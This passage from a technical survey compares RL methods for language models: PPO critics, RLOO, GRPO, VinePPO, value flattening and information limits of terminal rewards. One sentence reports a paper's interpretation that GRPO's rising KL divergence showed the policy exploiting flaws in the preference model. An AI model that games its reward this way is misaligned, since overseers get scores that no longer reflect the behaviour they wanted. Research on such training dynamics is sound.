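The argument is weaker for conversations and for agents, which are language models that act over many turns using tools such as web browsers. In a conversation, the next state depends on what the user writes. For an agent, it depends on what a program or web page returns, so *From Reasoning to Agentic* treats these transitions as random. The same tokens can succeed in one attempt and fail in another, which adds noise that does not come from the model's choices.

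The agent may also see only part of the situation. Two attempts can have identical text so far even though a file has changed in one of them, and a critic that reads only the text must give both the same value. But new information arrives during the episode, and a critic can use it, for example by lowering its estimate after a failed tool call. This makes a good critic more useful here than for a single response.

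The other two premises often still hold. Many agents receive one score at the end, and the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. But this concentration does not make a successful attempt likely, because the agent may have to get dozens of decisions right.

Length also makes credit assignment harder. According to the survey, typical RLHF responses are about 500 tokens long. In one software engineering setup, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If an agent makes one bad tool call on turn 3 and then fails, a method that scores only the whole response penalizes every correct action along with the mistake. The survey cites an experiment in which PPO with one reward per episode failed to learn good multi-turn behavior, while a method that also assigned credit to individual turns succeeded.

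### Baselines without a critic

REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, raises or lowers the probability of a whole response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline $b$:

$$\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Ahmadian and colleagues set $b$ to the average of all rewards so far in training. This takes almost no computation, but it doesn't account for differences between prompts. Suppose responses to an easy prompt average 5 and responses to a hard one average 1. With a baseline of 3, the update can make a poor response to the easy prompt more likely and a good response to the hard one less likely. These errors cancel on average, but they make the updates noisier.

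RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", avoids this by generating $k$ responses to the same prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

$$b_i=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

The model generates the responses independently, so $b_i$ does not depend on response $i$ and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With $\bar R$ for the average of all $k$ rewards, the other rewards sum to $k\bar R-R_i$, and the advantage is

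$$R_i-b_i=R_i-\frac{k\bar R-R_i}{k-1}=\frac{k}{k-1}\,(R_i-\bar R).$$

GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including response $i$, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Including the response's own reward only multiplies the advantage by the constant $(k-1)/k$, so the important difference is the division. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) gives both formulas.

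The scores in this example come from Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), a guide to its RLOO software:

| Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −4.00 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 4.67 | −2.67 | −0.73 |
| 5 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 1.46 |

Now suppose the four scores are 4.01, 4.02, 4.05 and 4.08. The RLOO advantages are a hundred times smaller, but the GRPO advantages stay the same. GRPO therefore gives a near tie as much weight as a large difference, even though a preference model ranks nearly equal responses unreliably.

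RLOO's baseline is itself noisy because it is an average of only $k-1$ scores. If the scores for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage has a variance of

$$\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k-1}.$$

With $k=2$ responses per prompt, RLOO has twice the variance it would have with a perfect prompt baseline, but with $k=4$ it has only a third more. A critic needs a mean squared error below $\sigma^2/3$ to estimate a prompt's average score better than RLOO does with four responses. A critic can also update its estimate as the response unfolds, whereas RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage.

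### The 2024 experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods on two datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts to summarize, and Anthropic-HH contains conversations in which an assistant should be helpful and harmless. The researchers used the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on both datasets and Llama-7B only on Anthropic-HH. For each combination of model and dataset, every reinforcement learning method used the same preference model.

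They first varied λ, which controls how much the advantage relies on the critic's estimates, testing values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each lower value. They concluded that the critic's bias did more harm than its noise reduction could offset.

The result may instead reflect a poor critic, since a λ below 1 does little harm if the critic is accurate. The experiment also covered only Llama-7B on Anthropic-HH. In the walking experiments of Schulman and colleagues, which gave rewards at every step, λ = 0 also did badly, but the best values were slightly below 1.

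Ahmadian and colleagues then removed clipping, and the reward stayed the same or rose slightly. Clipping had affected fewer than 5% of the losses in an average batch. On MuJoCo tasks, removing clipping had sharply lowered PPO's average score. But Ahmadian and colleagues made only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy had little opportunity to move far. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* found that GRPO clipped more as updates per batch increased, and that with eight or more, training eventually collapsed for most of the models tested. The low clipping rate in the 2024 experiments may therefore depend on how few updates the researchers made per batch.

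Some clipping results from numerical errors rather than changes in the policy. Hugging Face found that a 16-bit number format gave tokens slightly different probabilities during generation and training. These errors alone caused PPO to discard the gradient for about 3% of its data. RLOO discarded 20–40% because Hugging Face's version clips one probability ratio for the whole response, and the errors of all the tokens multiply together in that ratio.

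For the main comparison, GPT-4 judged responses to 1,000 test prompts against the reference summaries in TL;DR and the preferred replies in Anthropic-HH. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | Anthropic-HH, Pythia | Anthropic-HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
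| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Per-token policy gradient with λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

REINFORCE and the per-token policy gradient both use the final score in full. The main difference is that the per-token method uses a learned critic as its baseline. The two methods' results on TL;DR are almost identical, and with 1,000 prompts even the three-point gap for Llama could be due to chance. The learned baseline had no clear benefit, which supports the claim that modeling partial responses is unnecessary.

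RLOO's lead over REINFORCE has two possible causes. Its baseline is better, and it generates two or four responses to each prompt instead of one, so it trains on more data in the same number of steps.

### Was PPO a fair opponent?

On Anthropic-HH with Llama, PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the per-token policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied in one sentence that stretching can cause soreness or injury, while the RLOO models also advised stretching gradually. GPT-4 was told to choose the more helpful reply, so PPO's score of 32.0 may reflect a badly tuned run in which the model learned to stop early. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried three learning rates for RLOO but only two for PPO.

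Other researchers got much better results from PPO. Huang and colleagues used a carefully built version of PPO to train Pythia models on TL;DR, and their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model released by OpenAI. Hugging Face started from the same fine-tuned models and preference models. Its 6.9-billion-parameter RLOO model won 78.7% of comparisons with the reference summaries, slightly more than in the original study, but Hugging Face described RLOO only as competitive with PPO. RLOO was more clearly better in efficiency, using 50–70% less GPU memory and running two to three times as fast as PPO.

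*Unpacking DPO and PPO* is further evidence that the PPO baseline used by Ahmadian and colleagues was weak. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate preference model or newly generated responses. In their experiments, DPO beat PPO by 61.9 to 32.0 on Anthropic-HH with Llama. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, however, PPO beat DPO on all five datasets when both were used to train a 13-billion-parameter model, by an average of 0.7 points across a broad set of benchmarks.

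Another weakness is that Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's judgments against human ones. Chai and colleagues did, using summaries from the same TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 and human judges agreed in 58% of comparisons for a 2-billion-parameter model and 64% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These rates are uncertain because they come from only 50 examples per model, but a GPT-4 win rate is clearly not a direct measure of human preference.

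Finally, the responses were short. On Anthropic-HH with Llama, DPO's responses were the longest, at an average of 104 tokens. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a single score works as well for responses of thousands of tokens.

### Later comparisons on preference scores

The broadest later comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), also favors methods without a critic. It covers more than 3,500 training runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on TL;DR and Anthropic-HH. Every algorithm had the same computing budget, and the researchers tried three values for each of three settings. The table gives win rates in percent against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by a smaller and a larger model.

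| Method | Critic | TL;DR, 2B judge | Anthropic-HH, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | Anthropic-HH, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | No | 66 | 64 | 69 | 69 |
| GRPO | No | 65 | 63 | 75 | 68 |
| PPO | Yes | 54 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Actor-critic | Yes | 53 | 55 | 56 | 59 |

Actor-critic, a simpler policy-gradient method with a critic but without PPO's clipping, did about as badly as PPO. This suggests that the critic, rather than the clipping, was the problem. Spangher and colleagues instead blame PPO's limits on the size of each update, and they note that actor-critic's reward curves looked competitive during training.

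Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3.5 points. The judge was only 70% accurate. Its random errors would pull the win rates towards 50% and hide real differences, but systematic errors could favor one method. The study also used small models and fairly short texts.

*REINFORCE++* (2025) compares critic-free methods on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, with rewards from a preference model trained on about 700,000 comparisons. Its version of REINFORCE generates one response per prompt and normalizes the advantages over the whole batch. It scored 46.7, against 46.8 for GRPO with four responses per prompt, so a method can do well without comparing several responses to the same prompt. GRPO's reward rose quickly, but so did its KL divergence from the reference model, which the paper interprets as a sign that GRPO was exploiting flaws in the preference model.

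Experiments that keep the critic but lengthen each action help explain why ordinary PPO falls behind. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) grouped tokens into "macro actions" of 3, 5 or 10 tokens, or treated the whole response as one action. The score still came at the end, but every grouping got a higher reward than token-level PPO. On TL;DR, grouping raised the test reward from 0.84 to 1.41 for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 1.90 to 2.47 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Grouping also reached ordinary PPO's reward 1.7 to 2 times as fast.

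The best action length varied with the dataset and the measure. On TL;DR, treating the whole response as one action earned the highest reward, but GPT-4 gave the highest ratings to summaries from models trained with groups of five tokens. Groups of 10 did best on Anthropic-HH.

Chai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shorter distance between actions and rewards, which reduces the variance of the gradient. But with a terminal reward and no critic, grouping tokens doesn't change the gradient. The gain must come from other parts of PPO, such as the critic, λ and clipping. With λ = 0.95, the final score has a weight of $0.95^{50}$, or 8%, in the advantage of a one-token action 50 tokens before the end. With 10-token actions, that distance is five steps and the weight is 77%.

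Treating the whole response as one action does not always give the best results on longer replies. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B with PPO and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, where the replies averaged more than 500 tokens. The win rate was 18.7% with one reward for the whole response, 26.0% with a reward for each token and 30.4% with a reward for each short segment. Each version had its own preference model, so the versions differed in the quality of the reward as well as its timing. On a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, the whole-response version had a higher win rate than the token-level version (31.3% compared with 27.2%).

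These results show that the usual critics do little to assign credit within a response, not that such credit is useless. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO critics can distinguish good responses from bad ones but miss changes in value within a response. *PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) reports that RLHF increasingly relies on methods without a critic. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that these methods often outperform those with a poorly fitted critic, though they assign credit less finely.

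### How often the starting model succeeds

A strong starting model also helps because it already produces some good responses for the reward to reinforce. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by training models to produce one particular film quote. The reward was 0 if the quote was missing and between 0.5 and 1 if it was present, with a deduction for extra text.

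They also changed how often some models produced the quote before reinforcement learning. "Primed" models had extra training on the quote, while "suppressed" models had training that made them less likely to produce it. The percentages come from 10,000 responses per model.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, primed | 14.04% | 98.7% |
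| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, primed | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, primed | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Qwen2-7B initially produced the quote about once in 28 responses. Its reward barely moved for about 40 training steps and then rose quickly. Qwen3-1.7B initially produced the quote about once in 208 responses and reached 10%, which Clay and colleagues count as a failure. The primed version of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model learned almost perfectly, while the unprimed 8-billion-parameter model learned nothing, so size does not explain the difference. All the suppressed models started at 0% and stayed there.

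As in the unit-test example, rare success is an obstacle because a group of responses that all score 0 gives RLOO and GRPO no learning signal. With four responses per prompt, 13% of groups contain at least one success when the success rate is 3.5%, but only 2% do when it is 0.48%.

Clay and colleagues then replaced the near-binary reward with a graded one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the quote. The reward is $1-D/n$, where $D$ is the edit distance and $n$ is the length of the longer text. If the quote were "you never know", the response "you never knew" would need one change in 14 characters and score 0.93 instead of 0.

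With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.7%. However, for the primed Qwen3-1.7B, the graded reward led to fewer exact matches than the near-binary reward, probably because a close approximation already received almost the full reward.

A second experiment used a problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it 3.9% of the time before training and 10.2% after training with a pass-or-fail reward. With partial credit for five steps of the solution, it reached 92.2%. There is no universal threshold for the starting rate, since 3.9% was too low for the pass-or-fail reward here but 3.5% had been enough for the quote.

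The edit-distance and partial-credit rewards, which Clay and colleagues call "dense", both arrive only after the full response. The program computes the edit distance from the finished text, and a 32-billion-parameter model checks the completed solution for the five steps. The experiments changed how much detail the score contained but kept its timing the same. They show that a terminal reward can teach a behavior that is rare at first, if the reward distinguishes better failures from worse ones.

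Even a graded score needs useful differences between the model's own responses. Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quote at the start of training, did not learn it with the edit-distance reward either. The suppressed model in the mathematics experiment raised its partial-credit reward to about 0.6 but never gave the right answer. RLHF usually starts from a better position because its reward is graded and the fine-tuned model already writes responses of varying quality.

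## Critics trained on a final score

If a critic were exact, the timing of the reward would not affect the noise in the policy gradient, but critics for language models are far from exact. When researchers compared critics' predictions with estimates from repeated sampling, the predictions often stayed flat while the real chance of success rose and fell sharply. Most of this evidence comes from tasks scored by answer checkers, which compare a final answer with the known solution. There is less evidence for tasks scored by preference models.

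### One target for every prefix

A critic learns to predict the reward-to-go by regression. In the steady Hopper run, this target is about 1,500 at step 501 and 1,497 at step 502. The difference of 3 is the reward for one step, so each transition gives the critic new information about which steps earn reward. If a bad torque cuts that reward to 1, the two targets differ by only 1, and the lost reward is visible in a single run.

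Apart from the KL terms, every prefix of a response (the prompt plus the tokens so far) has the final score as its target, so the targets don't change at the token where the answer goes wrong. They are still correct on average. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value function is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. But each response shows only one continuation. To learn that a certain kind of step lowers the expected score, a critic therefore needs many different responses that contain similar steps and tend to end badly.

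The noise is especially large with a pass-or-fail reward. If a prefix leads to a correct answer half the time, its value is 0.5, but each training target is 0 or 1. The values also shift during training, because they depend on how the current policy would complete the response.

### Why PPO's responses shrank

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve AIME problems with long chains of reasoning. An answer checker gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They kept two common RLHF settings, λ = 0.95 and a critic that started as a copy of a reward model. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter.

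One cause was that the critic started as a reward model. Reward models tend to give lower scores to tokens before the end of a response, as in the summary from Huang and colleagues. A critic that starts this way predicts that value rises as the response goes on, whatever the response contains.

Each rise in the prediction produces a positive TD residual. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token and λ = 0.95, the weighted sum of these residuals is about 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2 for a token far from the end, and less for a token near it. Early tokens therefore get larger advantages than late ones whether or not they help. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this bias towards early tokens shortens the responses.

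A critic whose value estimates are too low could train the model to end responses early, even with wrong answers. For the token that ends a response, the advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's estimate. If the critic gives an early prefix a value of −4 and the reward for a wrong answer is −1, stopping there with a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 − (−4) = 3, while continuing has an advantage of about 0.2.

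The other cause was λ's effect on the critic's own targets. PPO commonly trains the critic towards the estimated advantage plus the critic's previous prediction. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no weight in the target for an early prefix or in an early token's advantage. The target comes almost entirely from the critic's own predictions, so early errors can persist.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes. In value pretraining, they froze the policy, generated responses with it and trained the critic on the full returns before reinforcement learning began. They also set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and to a lower value for the policy's advantages. The table gives accuracy on AIME with a context of about 8,000 tokens.

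| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| PPO with pretrained critic | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| PPO with pretrained critic | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| PPO with pretrained critic | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| PPO with pretrained critic | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| GRPO | No critic | No critic | 35.8 |

PPO did worse than GRPO when the policy's λ was 1. Lowering this λ to 0.99 added 12.5 points, which suggests that the pretrained critic had some useful information about how value changes within a response. Ahmadian and colleagues, by contrast, had found that with preference scores the reward was highest at λ = 1.

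The amount of value pretraining also affected accuracy. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining led to overfitting. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They attribute the fast drop to the critic learning the range of the scores, and the slower one to it learning which tokens matter.

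### Predictions that stay flat

Even a critic with good targets may miss changes in value within a response. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* calls this failure "Value Flattening" and measures it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with an answer checker. The researchers took 19 points in each of 64 responses, generated 128 to 256 new continuations from each point, and used the share of correct answers to estimate the true value. These estimates often jumped between neighboring points, while the critic's predictions barely moved or moved the other way. During training, the critic got better at separating correct responses from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

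The same pattern appeared in FrozenLake, a game in which a program must cross a grid while avoiding holes in the ice. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. With the same training settings, larger grids led to smoother and less accurate predictions, so the problem is not limited to language tasks.

They propose two causes, the first of which is the form of the loss. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$, $\bar v$ the average prediction over the response and $R$ the final score. Then

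$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalizes any variation in the predictions within a response. For example, predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a response that scores 1 have a loss of 0.31, of which 0.06 comes from the variation. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Flat predictions do not give the lowest average loss over many responses, however. Suppose half of all solutions to a problem contain a fatal error exactly halfway through. The true value is 0.5 before that point, then 0 for solutions with the error and 1 for the rest. A constant prediction of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25, while the true values have an average loss of 0.125. The penalty therefore favors flat predictions only while the critic cannot tell the fatal error from a correct step.

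The other proposed cause is repetition. Neighboring prefixes differ by one token, so the critic represents them almost identically. They also have the same target, so their gradients point in nearly the same direction. Training on every token adds up thousands of these similar updates, which pull neighboring predictions towards each other.

The remedy is to compute the critic's loss at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with a fourth at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The variation penalty then applies to only a few predictions, and the positions are far enough apart for their gradients to differ. The critic still predicts at every token to compute the policy's advantages. Its squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three positions. Compared with ordinary PPO, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6%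 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

Using four or eight positions also worked, but with 16 or 64 most of the gain disappeared. Three random positions gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Neither proposed cause easily explains this, because three random positions in a long response are usually far apart and incur the variation penalty just as rarely. Regular coverage of the later part of the response may matter more. Adding the position at 95% raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, but it cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1%.

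### Getting the direction of change wrong

Wang and colleagues tested whether a PPO critic predicts the direction in which the value changes. They used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and an answer checker, and took eight responses to each of 64 mathematics problems. At nine points in each response, they estimated the value from 128 continuations. The critic correctly predicted the direction of change between neighboring points 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

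In one solution, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by about 4 points. With λ = 1, the advantage at each token is $R-\hat V_t$, so this error gives the tokens just before the claim more credit than those just after it, although they should get less. Because the critic serves as a baseline, the error doesn't change the expected gradient, but it adds noise to each batch. When PPO makes several passes over the data, the error can also change which updates are affected by clipping.

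Their alternative critic, TPPO, predicts changes and adds them up. With a pass-or-fail reward, the value $V$ is the probability of success, and Bayes' rule describes how each new token changes it:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}-\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}=\log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{failure})}.$$

Suppose the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as common in continuations that succeed as in those that fail. The odds of success rise from 1 to 3, and the chance rises to 75%. The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, and their running sum gives the logarithm of the odds. Each number affects all later predictions, so its gradient combines the errors from that token onwards. Tokens therefore get different gradients even though they share a final score.

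A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.6% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks with TPPO and 34.6% with PPO, and an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% with TPPO and 37.5% with PPO. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed policy, TPPO's critic got the direction right 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for a standard critic with the same loss. This two-point gain seems too small to explain such a large improvement in the policy.

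They also report that TPPO got the sign of the advantage right 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO at the last four checkpoints. But the score is always 0 or 1 and TPPO's predictions always lie between those values, so the sign of $R-\hat V_t$ is automatically correct unless the sampled value equals the score exactly. An ordinary PPO critic can reverse the sign by predicting values above 1 or below 0. Part of TPPO's benefit may therefore come from keeping predictions within the possible range. A standard critic with this restriction beat ordinary PPO, although TPPO did better still.

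### Sampling continuations instead of training a critic

The sampled values in these tests can also replace the critic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) splits each solution into reasoning steps, generates nine continuations from the start of each step, and uses their average reward as the value at that point. This is possible because a language model can resume from any prefix it is given. The advantage of a step is the change in this average. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, every token in the step gets an advantage of 5/9, or about 0.56.

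These estimates are unbiased but noisy. When the true chance of success is 0.5, the average of nine continuations has a standard error of about 0.17. Most reasoning steps change the chance of success by much less than that, so the estimated advantage of a typical step is mostly noise. The errors average out over many responses.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with a carefully tuned PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, using an answer checker to provide the reward. They kept PPO's settings and changed only the value estimates. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO with both 1.1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models.

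The extra sampling made each training iteration up to five times slower for the smaller model and up to twice as slow for the larger one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds of the time with the larger one, because it needed far fewer iterations. It also avoided storing a critic, which would have taken 112 gigabytes of memory for the 7-billion-parameter model. Nine continuations worked better than one or three.

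The amount of text to generate grows quickly with solution length. A solution with 20 steps needs 180 continuations, each about half as long as the solution on average, so together they are about as long as 90 extra solutions. Doubling both the length and the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. For an agent, resuming from the middle of an attempt also means restoring any files and programs it has changed.

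The PPO critic in these experiments looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance. Its predictions accounted for 0.7 to 0.9 of the variation in returns. But for most of training, it did about as well as chance at picking the best of five possible next steps generated from the same point. A critic can predict returns well without telling better steps from worse ones, because much of the variation in returns can come from some problems being easier than others.

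### Preference models that score unfinished responses

For preference rewards, Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, proposes training the preference model itself so that its number at every token predicts the final score. Write $r_k$ for the number after $k$ tokens and $r_K$ for the final score. The usual Bradley–Terry loss gets two extra terms for each response:

$$0.01\sum_{k<K}(r_k-r_K)^2+0.1\sum_{k<K}(r_k-r_{k+1})^2.$$

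Training treats $r_K$ in the first sum and $r_{k+1}$ in the second as fixed targets, so the first sum matches Monte Carlo learning of a value function and the second matches temporal-difference learning. The method needs no new labels or changes to the network.

Given only the first half of each response in a pair, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter preference model picked the preferred response 60.1% of the time. The extra terms raised this to 88.9% and left accuracy on full responses at about 93.5%. The gain was much smaller for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 52.3% to 57.6%.

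This test compares two different responses, so it does not show whether the score changes at the right token. In one example, a model listing Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8, and the score dropped sharply at the mistake. A broader test is a benchmark in which models must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. On this benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.9 out of 100 after training on mathematics solutions with only their final answers labeled, but 23.7 after training on general preference data. The best model trained with labels for each step scored 78.3.

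Nikulkov then used the new preference model as the critic in PPO, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. A single frozen network supplied both the final score and the values. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, while scores from a separate preference model were similar. In another version, the critic was the same network with a small trainable add-on. An AI judge preferred the resulting policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary PPO policy in 34.3%. In the rest, the two tied or the judge's choice depended on the order of the responses.

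The new critic therefore saved resources but did not improve the responses. The PPO runs used λ = 1, so changes in the critic's predictions could affect the policy only through the baseline. The frozen network's values are also approximate. It predicts how responses in its training data would continue rather than how the current policy would continue, and its errors are correlated with its predictions. With exact values, they would be uncorrelated.

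An ordinary critic in this setup needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. Delaying the policy's training by 25 steps while the critic trained gave worse results because it wasted the data from those steps. Yuan and colleagues found value pretraining essential, but they used λ = 0.95, so errors in the initial critic biased the gradient. With λ = 1, those errors only add noise to the gradient.

### Unnecessary or badly trained

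These failures could mean that language models do not need critics. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes critic-free methods as the default, partly because a critic is usually a full-sized language model and doubles the memory needed. An ordinary critic often adds little benefit. In the experiments on Value Flattening, PPO scored slightly below GRPO with the smaller model and slightly above it with the larger one.

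However, changing only the critic's training was enough to put PPO ahead of GRPO. PPO with the loss computed at three or four positions beat GRPO by 6.3 points with the smaller model and 2.6 with the larger one, and TPPO beat GRPO by 6.2 and 7.4 points. Some critics also fail for simpler reasons, such as a learning rate that is too low. In *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, the critic's explained variance was −39 in one set of runs, far worse than predicting the same number every time. Raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's brought the explained variance to 0.11.

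*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) found another such failure in coding tasks where a program gives a graded score. Training often excludes truncated responses because their scores are unreliable. If the critic's data excludes them too, the critic learns the average score of completed responses only, and the policy can improve on that average while completing fewer responses. In one run, almost all responses ended up truncated. Keeping truncated responses in the critic's data but not the policy's prevented this.

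Even then, two of three runs collapsed. None of three collapsed when Zhou and colleagues also gave less weight to prompts with highly variable scores and split the critic's data into smaller batches. They also tested the critic from *Start Classifying* (2026), which learns values by classification instead of regression. On the coding tasks, its explained variance approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, so high explained variance does not prove that a critic is useful.

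VinePPO is the clearest evidence that assigning credit within a response is useful, because it changed only the value estimates. It has no critic, so it also shows that this credit can be assigned without training one. The case for better critics is strongest where responses are long and sampling from every step takes a lot of compute.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics, where a single wrong step can turn a certain success into a failure. A preference score for a short reply may instead depend on many small choices, none of them decisive, in which case a critic whose values barely change across the reply would do little harm. The results of Ahmadian and colleagues and of Nikulkov give little reason to expect that a better critic would improve responses trained on preference rewards, but neither study used accurate values to assign credit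 within a response. Running VinePPO with a preference model scoring each continuation would test this directly.

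## How much one score per episode can teach

A better critic makes better use of the final score but can't add information to it. Information theory limits how much a policy can learn from one score, and the limit does not rise with the length of the episode. Still, a policy that starts from a strong pretrained model may need very little information to improve a lot, which is a reason to doubt some researchers' conclusion that training on one score per episode must be extremely inefficient.

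### Bits per episode

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The average information in an outcome $R$ is its entropy:

$$H(R)=-\sum_r P(r)\log_2 P(r).$$

Whatever the learner needs to find out, such as which strategy works best, one outcome can supply at most $H(R)$ bits about it on average. For a pass-or-fail outcome with pass rate $p$, this becomes

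$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A pass/fail score gives at most 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and about 0.08 bits at 1%. A model that almost always fails learns little from another failure. The formula doesn't include the number of tokens, so at a given pass rate the limit is the same for a one-word answer and a million-token attempt.

How much a score can teach depends on the model's pass rate for that prompt. If a model always solves half the problems in a batch and never solves the rest, its average pass rate is 50%, but new scores on those problems contain no information.

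A graded score can carry more than 1 bit, but noise limits how much of it is useful. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and independent random noise, both normally distributed with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$. The score then carries

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_n^2}\Big)$$

bits about quality. This is half a bit if the two variances are equal, and 2 bits if quality varies 15 times as much as the noise. Halving the standard deviation of the noise adds at most 1 bit.

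A preference model always gives the same response the same score, so scoring it again can't average out the model's errors. The model's information about what the labelers wanted also comes only from their original judgments. Ouyang and colleagues collected 33,000 rankings of four to nine responses. Four responses have 24 possible orders, or 4.6 bits, and nine have 362,880, or 18.5 bits. The rankings therefore contain at most about 150,000 to 610,000 bits, however many responses the model later scores.

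The labelers' disagreements lower this further. They agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If each labeler independently departed from a shared judgment 16% of the time, which would produce that rate, one comparison would carry about 0.36 bits of information about that judgment.

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, uses the argument to estimate how much information each kind of training provides. Supervised learning, which corrects the model at every token, provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while policy-gradient methods provide a roughly constant amount per episode. By this estimate, if an episode has thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning provides about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning.

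The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token of that text provides up to 16 bits of information at first and perhaps 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score after 10,000 tokens of reasoning provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents that generate a million tokens per attempt, the score provides less than one millionth of a bit per token.

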